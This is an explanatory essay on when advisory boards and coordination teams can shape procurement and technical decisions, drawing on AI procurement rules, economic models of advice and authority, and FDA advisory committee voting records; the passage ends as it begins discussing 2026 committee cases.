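# Whether advisory bodies can shape technical and procurement decisions inside organisations

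## Advisory bodies and the departments that hold budgets and decisions

An advisory body is a board, council or committee that may recommend actions but cannot approve, block or fund them. Governments, hospitals and companies all have them. Marchsteiner writes in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview for the US Congress, that federal advisory bodies usually exist so that experts and affected parties can exchange ideas on policy and make recommendations to the government. Many organisations also have a coordination team, a permanent staff group that aligns the work of several departments but cannot give them orders. Both work alongside a deciding department, the unit that holds the budget, signs the contract or makes the technical choice.

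Advisory bodies can change what an organisation buys, builds or releases, but only under conditions that many of them lack. Someone has to ask for the advice while the decision is still open. The body needs evidence that the department does not already have, and a way to reach the person who decides. Then someone, often a contract manager or an engineer who never attended a board meeting, has to carry out the advice.

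### Outside boards, internal teams and the powers they lack

Outside and mixed boards draw some or all of their members from beyond the organisation, while coordination teams consist of its own staff. US federal law makes nearly the same distinction. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* regulates committees that advise the President or an agency, but exempts committees made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. Unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, the committees it covers serve "solely for advisory functions", and the President or a federal officer makes the decision.

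An organisation can have both internal and external advisory bodies. The City of San José's *AI Policy Manual*, a template for other public agencies, provides for a working group of departmental staff and an advisory group of outside experts and members of the public. The advisory group meets quarterly, and the agency keeps decision-making power. According to *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), a study of the options open to AI companies, internal boards get information more easily and understand the company better, but management can disband them and their influence depends on good relationships. Outside boards are more independent but may wait longer for the information they need.

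Neither kind of body normally controls money, contracts or technical sign-off (the decision that a system is fit to run). A body without these powers cannot add a project to the budget or remove one, and it cannot hold a supplier to a promise. It can report a fault in a system but cannot keep the system switched off.

A board therefore has to work through the people who do have these powers, and some boards do this very well. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, while real authority is effective control over the outcome. If a finance director signs every purchase that the security reviewer supports, and no others, the director has the formal authority and the reviewer has most of the real authority.

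### From advice on request to veto

Referral is the step at which a decision goes to the advisory body, by choice or because a rule requires it. The rules determine what the body can do next. The table lists these powers from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the body gets | What the deciding department can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | A chance to answer when the department asks | Not ask, ask late, or ignore the answer |
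| Mandatory consultation | A hearing before the decision | Decide against the advice without saying why |
| Duty to respond | Reasons, when the department departs from the advice | Decide against the advice and give its reasons |
| Approval step | A point at which work or spending waits for its agreement | Revise the plan, appeal to someone senior, seek a waiver, or find a route around the step |
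| Veto | A refusal that the department cannot override | Drop the plan or come back with a different one |

A body that can approve or veto decisions does more than advise. In practice, one body may hold several of these powers for different tasks. The London School of Economics policy brief *The role and influence of the UK's Committee on Climate Change* (2018) describes a committee that answers requests from the UK government and the devolved administrations, recommends emissions targets that Parliament then sets, and reports every year on progress. The government has a legal duty to respond to the progress report. Under the UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008*, ministers must also consult the committee when they prepare their periodic report on the impact of climate change. The committee must give its advice at least six months before the last date for laying that report before Parliament,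 which leaves ministers enough time to revise part of it, and must then publish the advice.

A duty to respond does not oblige ministers to accept advice, but it creates a record of what they agreed to. For example, the reply that the UK Government (2023) laid before Parliament addresses the committee's recommendations to departments and devolved administrations. *The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (Averchenkova et al., 2018) lists other conditions for an effective adviser: a clear statutory mandate, strong leadership, adequate resources and sufficient powers to hold the government to account.

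Consultation can also be much weaker than this. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which issues management rules to federal agencies, published a memorandum on their use of AI. It covers "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to public programmes. Before an agency deploys one, a reviewer who did not help develop it comments on the impact assessment. The agency must share those comments with the official who has to sign to accept the risk, but the memorandum does not require that official to answer the reviewer.

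Approval requirements can have exceptions. Under the same memorandum, an agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard by written determination, and small, short pilots are exempt once that officer has certified them. Veto powers seem to be rare, at least in technology companies. According to *How to design an AI ethics board*, the only ethics board with binding powers in 2023 was Meta's Oversight Board, which can override the company's content moderation decisions. Even this power rests on a contract, and the worst legal consequence of ignoring such a board is liability for breach.

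### One purchase, from need to renewal

Timing matters as much as power, as a hypothetical purchase illustrates. A county benefits office has a backlog of applications for housing support. Its director wants an AI tool that reads each application, along with the payslips and tenancy papers, and flags those that look incomplete or doubtful. The director holds the budget, the county's purchasing office signs contracts, and the IT department decides what may run on the network. The county also has an outside AI advisory group that meets every quarter and a small internal AI team, but neither can stop the purchase.

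**Need.** At this point the office has a backlog and an idea, and advice is easiest to act on. On the assessment form in the City of San José template, departments explain why they chose automation and what other approaches they considered. In the county, the answer might be that most incomplete applications lack the same payslip, because the request for it is on the last page of the form. A new form would cost very little. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a companion memorandum on purchasing, also starts at this stage. It calls for agencies to bring together a team from several disciplines while they are still identifying requirements, and for the team to help draw up a first list of risks. A group that meets four times a year can easily miss this stage. Staff may also not know what the rules require, since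 AI guidance has been added to older procurement rules and the combination, according to the think tank FAS, can be difficult for agencies and vendors to navigate.

**Budget.** Once the county has set money aside for software, the director cannot readily spend it on two more caseworkers. Following advice to solve the problem another way would now mean reopening the budget. The sum can also determine how the software is bought. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and found that staff could often make purchases below a cost threshold at their own discretion. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) points out that subscriptions and donated tools can also arrive without triggering review. If the director begins with a cheap subscription, the advisory group may never hear of it. Some governments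 add a central spending approval at this stage.

**Specification.** The office now writes a request for proposals, which tells vendors what the county wants and how it will score their bids. This is the best time to add safeguards, because a change requires only a few lines of text. The internal team could propose that the tool may flag an application but only a caseworker may refuse one, or that bidders must report error rates separately for applications in Spanish. The team should also read the scoring sheet, because a safeguard that earns no points will probably not affect who wins. In one city that Johnson and colleagues describe, ten evaluators gave each vendor from 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and its team's qualifications, then met to pick three vendors for a live demonstration.

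While an organisation is choosing a vendor, advice can still change which one wins, but the adviser may have little information. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets, a form with 23 open questions that a coalition of US state and local governments gives to AI vendors. Vendors described the purpose of their products fairly well, but 21 of the 39 gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure without giving a number. None of the reported evaluations used publicly available data. The forms are voluntary and often public, so vendors may disclose more in private, and Kuehnert and colleagues see them mainly as a way to start a conversation. Still, an adviser who has only the form cannot tell the director whether the tool works. A trial on the county's own past applications would help far more, and the Office of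 Management and Budget tells federal agencies to test proposed systems before awarding a contract wherever practicable.

The contract is the last stage at which the county can get a safeguard by negotiation alone. The federal purchasing memorandum offers examples of terms to ask for: regular monitoring by the agency, evaluation on data that the vendor cannot see, a ban on training commercial models with the agency's non-public data without its consent, and terms that make it affordable to leave. Agencies should also consider requiring notice before the vendor adds new AI features. Safeguards left out of the contract are hard to add later. The cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues had to sign before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall, and often did not renegotiate afterwards. Once harms appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. *Fairness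 Theatre* likewise argues that procurement contracts hinder fairness work by cutting the channels through which a buyer could later have a system adjusted.

Suppose the advisory group first sees the tool at deployment, during its spring meeting, and recommends a different product. That advice comes too late unless the county is willing to pay for two products. Advice to change the model also comes too late if the contract gives the county no right to changes. The county can still act on advice about its own conduct, such as training caseworkers, limiting the tool to one type of application for the first months, or keeping a manual process ready in case the tool fails. Someone with technical sign-off can do more. AI systems that run as federal information systems need an agency official's authorization before deployment, and an adviser who reaches that official in time may get a delay that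 the group could not impose.

When the contract term ends, the county has to decide whether to renew, and advice becomes easier to act on. The county also now has its own experience with the system. If the office has recorded how often caseworkers overruled a flag, the advisory group can argue from two years of local results. The federal rules apply to options to extend an existing contract, and include advice that agencies set criteria for retiring a system. But the contract can limit the county's choice. If the vendor holds the data in a format that nobody else can read, the director will probably renew regardless of what the group recommends.

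### Whether, on what terms and when

An advisory body's influence is the difference between what the organisation decided and what it would have decided without the advice. This is harder to observe than the acceptance rate, which is the share of recommendations that match what the decision-maker later did. Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026) used the UK government's written acceptance of its climate advisers' recommendations as a proxy for policy impact, but a department can accept advice to do what it had already planned.

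Advice can change whether a project goes ahead, the terms and safeguards attached to it, or its timing. In the county, the group might persuade the director to fix the form and buy nothing. It might accept the purchase but secure a rule that only a caseworker may refuse an application. Or it might get the launch moved from June to September so that the tool can be tested on old cases first.

Counting only cancelled projects may understate what advisory bodies achieve, because they can also change the contract terms of projects that go ahead. If software misreads a tenant's payslip, for example, those terms can determine whether the tenant gets a phone call or a refusal. Such changes are easy to overlook because the records show the project as approved. Finding them requires comparing the draft sent to the advisers with the final contract. An advisory body may even have influence without giving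 advice, if a department drops a weak proposal because it expects hard questions.

Delay is the most ambiguous of these effects. Three extra months can be very useful if the county runs a trial in that time and is prepared to act on the result. If the tool instead goes live unchanged in September rather than June, some applicants avoid being wrongly flagged over the summer, while others wait longer in the backlog. The advisory group has still had influence, but whether the delay did any good depends on how many applicants were affected in each way.

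## Why decision-makers follow advice they are free to ignore

Directors often follow advice they are free to ignore, because they lack the time or knowledge to work out a better answer. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who has formal authority and a subordinate who can only recommend. The superior can overrule the subordinate, but she often does not know whether she should.

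### Authority and information

A superior and a subordinate have to choose among several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. Some of the projects would do so much damage that choosing without information is worse than doing nothing. The superior learns the value of every project with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e.

- If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best, and the recommendation makes no difference.
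- If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it. It may not be her first choice, but on average it is better than nothing.
- If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

The subordinate's choice prevails when he is informed and his superior is not, which has probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that she is informed and e the probability that he is. If he is informed 70% of the time and she is informed 20% of the time, his choice prevails in 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, or 56%, of cases. If she is informed 60% of the time instead, his choice prevails in 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, or 28%, of cases. His real authority has halved, although her formal authority is unchanged.

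This calculation holds the subordinate's effort fixed. In the full model, he works less hard when he expects the superior to overrule him, so e falls as E rises, by an amount that depends on his cost of effort. With a simple quadratic cost, halving (1 − E) also halves e, from 0.7 to 0.35, and his choice then prevails in only 14% of cases. The pair would also be slightly less likely to find any project (74% of the time instead of 76%), although more of the projects they found would be the ones she prefers.

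An advisory body can be on either side of this model. A specialist committee that knows far more than the minister it advises is like the informed subordinate, and the minister follows its recommendations because he or she has no better information. But in many organisations, a department makes the proposal and the advisory body comments on it to a chief executive. The body's work then raises E, meaning the executive learns more about the proposal and can overrule the department more often. A department may resist review even when it has nothing to hide, because review reduces its real authority.

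Aghion and Tirole also describe conditions, such as an overloaded superior, that give subordinates more real authority without any change in the rules. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each of them and accepts more of what they propose. Some overload can be good for the organisation, because subordinates have more reason to look for good projects when their superior is too busy to interfere.

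Urgency also discourages checking, because the sooner a project will become obsolete, the less time it makes sense to spend checking it. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a subordinate might therefore gain by delaying a proposal that the superior would dislike, although the delay could make the superior suspicious. Staff may delay referring a project to an advisory body for the same reason.

The cost of reversing a decision also affects whether decision-makers follow advice. Suppose a department can start work without approval, and stopping the work later would cost £100,000. A superior who discovers an alternative worth £50,000 more will let the project continue, because she gains from switching only if the alternative is worth over £100,000 more. Advice that arrives after a contract is signed must also justify the cost of reversal, so it can correct large mistakes but rarely small ones.

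### How much a biased adviser can convey

So far the superior has only had to accept or reject a project, but many decisions are about quantities, such as how long to test a system or how much to spend on it. The adviser may then want a little more or less than the decision-maker does. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much of the adviser's information reaches the decision-maker in this situation. It models advice as "cheap talk", meaning that the message itself does not affect either side's payoff and the receiver cannot check it. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) works through the simplest version, in which every state of the world is equally likely and each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual decision and the one it would prefer.

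Suppose a manager has to decide how many days to test a new system. The right number could be anything from 0 to 100, and only the adviser knows it. The manager wants the right number, but the adviser, who is more cautious, wants five days more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the adviser's bias b is 0.05.

The adviser cannot simply report the right number. If the manager believed every report, the adviser would do better by adding five days to each one. The manager would know this and subtract five, so the adviser would then add ten.

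Vaguer advice can still work. The adviser says only which of several ranges contains the right number, and the manager picks its midpoint. For this to be stable, an adviser whose number lies on the boundary between two ranges must be equally happy with either of the manager's responses. Because the adviser prefers a higher number than the manager does, each range has to be longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 20 days here.

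Because each range is longer than the last, only a limited number fit on the scale. If the first has length L, then N ranges have a total length of NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, the adviser can send at most N distinct messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. With b = 0.05, 2N(N − 1)b is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the limit is three.

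The adviser can in effect say "short", "medium" or "long", with boundaries at about 13 and 47 days, and the manager responds with about 7, 30 or 73 days of testing. An adviser who knows that the right number is 13.3 days would like 18.3, which is halfway between the first two responses, and is therefore indifferent between "short" and "medium".

The manager's expected loss is about 0.016, which corresponds to a typical error of about 13 days. Without advice, the manager would choose 50 days every time, and the loss would be 0.083, a typical error of about 29 days. If the adviser made the decision, the loss would be 0.0025, a typical error of about 5 days. The table applies Ottaviani's formulas to other levels of bias. In the last column, the adviser decides but may not exceed 1 − b, which would be 95 days in the example.

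| Bias (b) | Distinct messages | Loss if the manager decides after advice | Loss if the adviser decides | Loss if the adviser decides below a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Once the bias reaches 0.25, the adviser has only one message and so conveys no information. The manager may still hold meetings and read reports, but the decision will be the same as it would have been without them.

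The exact threshold depends on messages arriving as sent. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that if some messages get garbled, advice can carry information when the adviser's bias is up to 0.5. A manager who suspects an error treats a low report as if the true number were somewhat higher. This brings the decision closer to what the adviser wanted and gives them less reason to exaggerate.

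Experience with an adviser also helps managers interpret the advice. Ottaviani considers an adviser who cannot tell which managers will take a report at face value. If half of them will, the adviser can end up overstating every recommended testing time by ten days. Experienced managers subtract the ten days and get the right figure, while the others test for ten days too long.

### When to let the adviser decide

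In Ottaviani's version of the model, whenever advice conveys any information, the manager would do better to let the adviser decide. The adviser's decision would always be wrong by the same small amount, whereas much of what the adviser knows is lost when it is passed on as advice. Letting the adviser decide is also better than having no advice, as long as the adviser's bias is below about 0.289.

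In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) extended this result beyond the simplest case. He found that a decision-maker should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the decision-maker's own uncertainty, and that in some cases it is best to give control to an intermediary. He also found that a superior who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict is extreme. The veto result concerns a superior and a better-informed subordinate, so it does not settle whether AI safety boards should have a veto over the companies they advise.

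The case for delegation is weaker when the decision is yes or no. In the model in *Accept or Reject*, advice to an uninformed decision-maker leads to the same outcome as delegation. The adviser only has to recommend "accept" often enough for the recommendation to remain credible, and as the adviser's bias grows, the decision-maker accepts more bad projects. Many review boards give this kind of advice, so formal power to decide might change less than their members expect.

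Delegating a decision to an expert can also change what the expert learns. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* examines experts who choose what to investigate. An expert who makes the decision studies whatever serves their own aims, but one who has to persuade a decision-maker may study questions that matter to both of them. Taking the expert's advice can therefore be better than delegating the decision. For example, a safety team that could stop any project by itself might look only for hazards, while a team that had to convince a product manager would also need to find out what a delay would cost.

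### When the department knows more than the board

In all of these models, the adviser knows something the decision-maker doesn't. Review boards are often in the opposite position. In the county benefits example, the outside board would learn about the AI tool mainly from the department that wants to buy it and the vendor that wants to sell it. The department becomes the biased sender, and the board has to work out how much to believe before it can give advice.

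Reversing the testing example shows how this limits a board. Suppose the department knows the right number of testing days and wants five fewer. Three messages are still possible, but the longest range is now at the bottom of the scale, so "this system needs little testing" would cover everything from 0 to about 53 days. A perfectly neutral board with no other source could tell the chief executive no more than that, however expert its members were.

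Giving the board or the executive more power may make departments more likely to withhold information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate shares early information only if he expects to gain from his superior being better informed. Suppose he has a 70% chance of finding his favourite project himself. He does better to keep his superior uninformed if her choice of project would give him half of his possible benefit, and to help her if it would give him 80%. Departments whose aims are close to the reviewer's will therefore volunteer information, but those that most need review may not.

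*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on a similar problem with 466 participants. A worker knew which of four situations applied, while a manager knew only the odds. In three of the situations, the same project was best for both. In the fourth, each had a favourite project that paid them 120 points and the other person 10, and a compromise project paid each of them 80. The manager could either decide after receiving a message from the worker or let the worker decide, with the option of ruling out some projects. The fourth situation came up 25%, 40% or 60% of the time, depending on the group.

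Workers mostly told the truth when their interests matched the manager's. When interests conflicted, they misled the manager in all but 2% to 12% of cases, in which they admitted the conflict or declined to give information. Managers knew how common conflicts were and adjusted how much they relied on the messages. In the second round of sessions, as conflicts rose from 40% to 60%, the statistical association between the facts and the workers' messages fell only from 0.71 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the association between the messages and the managers' decisions fell from 0.61 to 0.41. Advice can evidently lose much of its effect while remaining nearly as informative as before.

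Even so, the managers in the group with the most conflict listened so much that they earned less than if they had ignored every message and always chosen the project that favoured them in a conflict. Managers also preferred to keep the decision for themselves, doing so in 63% to 71% of cases when they could have delegated with restrictions, and in 85% to 94% when the only alternative was to let the worker choose freely.

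The participants met a new anonymous partner in each round, so a worker who misled a manager faced no consequences later. A department that deals with the same board every quarter has more to lose by misleading it, but also more time to learn which questions the board never asks.

A board can avoid much of the problem by asking for evidence it can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from settings with verifiable information, where a sender can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. In those settings, silence is informative. If the board knows that a vendor ran an accuracy test and the results are missing from the file, it can reasonably assume they were poor. If the board cannot tell whether anyone ran a test, it cannot draw that inference and needs results of its own, such as those from a trial on the county's past applications.

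### How far people move towards advice

The models assume that people calculate correctly what a piece of advice is worth. Psychologists have measured what people actually do with it. In the standard experiment a participant estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser's figure that the participant moves:

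weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a manager expects a software migration to take 10 months, an adviser says 20 and the manager settles on 13, the manager has moved 3 months of the 10-month gap and so given the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, and 1 means the manager adopted it completely. When neither person has reason to think their estimate is better than the other's, it is sensible to average the two, which gives a weight of 0.5. Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio (2019), in *Paying due heed to others' opinions*, cite a weight of about 0.3 as the usual finding, so people typically give advice less weight than averaging would.

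Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) reports three studies of how much weight people give advice and a fourth of how much they are willing to pay for it. Participants gave their own opinions more weight than the adviser's. They also formed views of an adviser's quality quickly, and a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain. People may discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own estimate but see only the adviser's conclusion. If so, a board that explains its reasoning should have more influence than one that sends only recommendations.

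The largest set of pooled figures comes from *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which combined 346 results from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advice from advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% when the descriptions were neutral and 48% when they suggested high quality. Of the characteristics examined, only this information about the adviser independently affected the overall weight people gave to advice. A strong reputation therefore helps, but people still gave slightly more weight to their own judgement than to the advisers who seemed best.

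An average weight of 0.3 on advice could mean that everybody moved 30% of the way towards it, or that three people in ten adopted it and the other seven ignored it. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, the most recent meta-analysis, presented as a conference talk by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, distinguishes these cases by sorting each response into declining the advice, adopting it or compromising. Across more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies, compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare. The studies varied a great deal, however, and in some people declined advice more often than they compromised.

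Many decisions in organisations are all or nothing. A manager can test for 13 months instead of 10, but an agency cannot sign 30% of a contract. Advice that shifts an official's opinion modestly may not change an all-or-nothing decision, but it could if the official was already close to choosing the other way.

These experiments do have one great advantage over records from real organisations, which seldom include a first estimate. The researcher knows what the participant thought before receiving the advice, so the weight of advice measures influence directly.

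The experiments on advice-taking are weak evidence of how departments behave. The participants are usually individuals estimating something like the distance between two cities or the date of a historical event. They have no budget to protect and no supplier waiting for an answer, and nobody will blame them later for taking the advice. They also receive the adviser's estimate automatically, while a real advisory body may never hear about the decision.

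In experiments, pairs of people gave advice less weight than individuals did, apparently because they were more confident in their answers. The pairs were strangers, so this is only weak evidence that a department that has spent six months agreeing on a plan would resist advice even more.

### What the department needs from the body

A department may also follow advice it does not believe, because it needs something from the adviser. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) developed this idea, known as resource dependence, in *The External Control of Organizations*. They argue that an organisation gives way to those who control something it needs. The pressure is greatest when the resource is important, the supplier is free to withhold it and there are few other sources. They wrote mainly about relations between organisations, but the reasoning also applies to an advisory body and a department inside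 one organisation.

Expertise is the most obvious thing an advisory body can supply. If a county benefits office has nobody who can judge an accuracy test, it has good reason to listen to an advisory group with two statisticians. The group loses much of this influence if the office can hire a consultant who answers within a week and is easier to please.

The office's wish for legitimacy gives an advisory group leverage only if the group can refuse its approval and people outside will hear about the refusal. Tenants' organisations, for example, may accept a new AI tool more readily if an independent group supports it, so the office has a reason to seek the group's approval. But if the office can get the same benefit by announcing that it has consulted an independent group, the group has to meet, but the office doesn't need its approval.

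Legal cover depends on what goes into the record. An official who signs to accept the risk of a system wants to be able to show later that an independent reviewer found no serious problem. A written objection in the file makes the signature harder to defend if something goes wrong. The official may therefore agree to another month of testing to have the objection withdrawn, even though the reviewer cannot block anything. An oral warning at a meeting without minutes gives the official much less reason to agree.

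An advisory body can also offer decision-makers access to their superiors. Suppose the internal AI team meets the county's chief executive every month, while the director of the benefits office sees her twice a year. The director may accept the team's changes to one contract, hoping for support for next year's budget. This has little to do with the quality of the advice, and the director would probably stop making such concessions if the team lost its monthly meeting.

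The advisory body also depends on the department, which often decides whether it gets the documents, staff time and early notice of projects it needs. Senior managers may decide whether its members are reappointed. If the body is more dependent than the department, it has a reason to soften its advice or to recommend only what the department is already willing to do. The department would then accept most of its recommendations, but they would have very little influence on its decisions.

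## How often advice is followed, and how much of that is influence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually acts in line with the votes of its drug advisory committees, although it is free to ignore them. Both the votes and its decisions are public, so researchers can compare them over many years. The comparison gives a good estimate of how often the agency and its advisers agree, but much weaker evidence of how often advice changed a decision.

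### Who convenes the committees and who decides

A company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug in the United States. As McKinsey's *FDA advisory committee outcomes* explains, FDA staff first review the application and identify questions they want outside help with. The agency may then convene a committee, whose members hear presentations, discuss the questions and usually vote. Afterwards, the agency decides whether to approve the drug.

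Most members of FDA advisory committees are medical and scientific experts from outside the agency, and some represent patients, consumers or industry. The membership changes from meeting to meeting, as temporary members join particular meetings for their expertise. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that temporary members filled 658 of 1,315 places at 88 meetings.

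The fullest record is *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), which covers all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. Committees voted on whether to approve a new drug at 219 meetings, and on a new use for an existing drug at 59. Another 28 votes concerned safety measures such as a label warning, and eight concerned withdrawing an accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on an intermediate measure of benefit while the company runs further trials. At 82 meetings the members did not vote on any regulatory action.

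### Two agreement rates

Daval and colleagues compared 298 votes with what the FDA did, leaving out ties, votes that a later vote replaced and actions they could not classify. The agency's action matched 262 of the votes, or 88%. For new drugs, the researchers measured agreement at two dates.

| New drugs | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a positive vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
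| Approved after a negative vote | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| FDA action matched the vote | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |

An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), found less agreement. The FDA's action matched the committee's vote in 78% of 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015.

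Some of the difference comes from how long the researchers gave the FDA to act. Zhang and colleagues allowed one year. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that Zhang and colleagues counted 48 new products as departures because the FDA had not approved them after a favourable vote, but that the FDA later approved 29 of them. The time limit matters even more for safety votes. Zhang and colleagues counted 13 departures in 27 safety votes, nearly all because the FDA had not taken the recommended step within a year. Daval and colleagues, who set no time limit, found 3 in 26.

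The time limit cannot fully explain the difference, though. Without the safety votes, the agreement rate in the older study rises only to 80%, while the one-year rate for new drugs and new uses in the newer study is 86%. The remaining six points could reflect the different years or product types, since the older sample included some medical devices. The researchers also coded votes differently. When a committee voted on several questions, Daval and colleagues counted one favourable answer as a positive vote, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose a single question per meeting.

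The cut-off date also affects whether the FDA or its advisers look more cautious, so an acceptance rate is hard to interpret without it. One year after the vote, the FDA had not approved 22 drugs that its advisers supported and had approved 8 that they opposed. By November 2022, those numbers were 5 and 20. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe an agency more conservative than its advisers, while Daval and colleagues describe one more inclined to approve.

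### Why high agreement can mean little influence

Committee votes and FDA decisions would often agree even if they were unrelated, because most of both are favourable. In the sample of 207 new drugs, committees supported 71% and the FDA eventually approved 78%. Unrelated votes and decisions with those proportions would match about 62% of the time, so the 88% agreement rate should be compared with 62% rather than with zero.

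The committee and the FDA look at the same trials, so if a drug clearly works, both will probably favour it without either persuading the other. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high agreement: the advisers often convince the FDA, they accurately predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA organises the meeting in a way that favours the decision it wants. All three would produce the same 88%, so the figure doesn't show how much the advisers influenced the FDA. A hospital unit that advises on buying medical technology has the same difficulty when it reports how often managers followed its advice.

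The FDA also writes the questions its advisory committees vote on. For the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, it asked whether approval should wait for the results of further trials. Both committees voted to wait, and the FDA approved both drugs before the results came in. A committee asked whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks might have voted differently on the same evidence. Daval and colleagues found that the wording varied a great deal, even between questions about the same kind of decision. A yes or no vote also does not show how confident members were. Zhang told Brennan that the study would miss hesitations members expressed along with their votes.

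Who attends can also affect the result. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a panel narrowly supported wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they are safe and beneficial. According to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, agency staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest before the panel met. If an agency chooses members who already share its view, it can follow their advice every time without the advice changing any of its decisions.

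In the table, approval followed 97% of positive votes and 33% of negative ones, a gap of 63 percentage points before rounding. This does not mean that a positive vote raises a drug's chances by that much, because drugs that lose a vote usually have weaker evidence behind them, and the FDA would have approved fewer of them anyway.

As an invented example, suppose that without any committee the FDA would have approved 135 of the 147 drugs in the positive group (92%) and 24 of the 60 in the negative group (40%). The gap between the groups would then be 52 percentage points even without advice. If advice only moved the FDA towards the vote, the committees would have changed 11 of the 207 decisions (about 5%), seven from rejection to approval and four from approval to rejection. The real counterfactual numbers could be much higher or lower, but these are consistent with the published votes.

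Delays between the vote and the FDA's decision also complicate the comparison. Among drugs that the FDA approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. A company can finish another trial in that time, so some approvals that seem to reject the committee's advice may be based on evidence that its members never saw.

### Decisions that never reach a committee

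The human drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but 18 times in 2021, and meetings with votes on new drugs fell from 26 to 8. The agreement rate stayed roughly steady over the same years. If the committees had changed one decision for every ten meetings throughout, they would have changed about five in 2012 and two in 2021, and the agreement rate would not have shown this decline.

The fall looks steeper when measured as the share of approved drugs that had gone to a committee first. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) describes another study by Daval and colleagues, which found that this share was 59% for drugs approved in 2011 and 6% for those approved in 2021. The researchers asked the FDA to publish its criteria for referral so that the public could check whether individual cases met them.

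An agency sometimes has an obvious reason not to consult a committee again. A few months after the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, the agency authorised that dose without reconvening the committee. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a literature review, similarly interprets the wider record as showing that the FDA uses committees for public legitimacy but avoids them before controversial reversals. The figures fit that interpretation, but they also fit more ordinary ones. Meetings take a lot of preparation, and the agency may have come to rely more on its own reviewers.

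### The votes of 2025 and 2026

The FDA went against its advisers in three of seven cases in 2025, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. From 2020 to 2024, it went against its advisers 16% of the time.

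Seven cases are too few to show that the agency had begun to depart from advice more often. If the true rate were still 16%, three or more departures in seven would happen by chance about 9% of the time. Jefferies counts five meetings for 2020 where Daval and colleagues count 18, so it seems to use a narrower definition, and the two series should not be combined.

The change in policy is clearer than the change in the rate. In April 2025 Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, limited the role of drug company employees on advisory committees. That September George Tidmarsh, the head of the agency's drug centre, said of meetings on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed." The FDA went nine months without a meeting on a drug application, until 30 April 2026.

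New leaders reversed this policy. Makary left in May 2026, and the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, and the acting head of the biologics centre, Karim Mikhail, said publicly that they wanted more meetings, according to a former FDA official in BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*. In September the FDA (2026) began a national search for new committee members. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported another change of leadership on 1 December. Referrals can quickly stop again if they depend on who runs the agency.

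Four applications that went to committees between April and July 2026 show that influence is hard to see even when every step is public.

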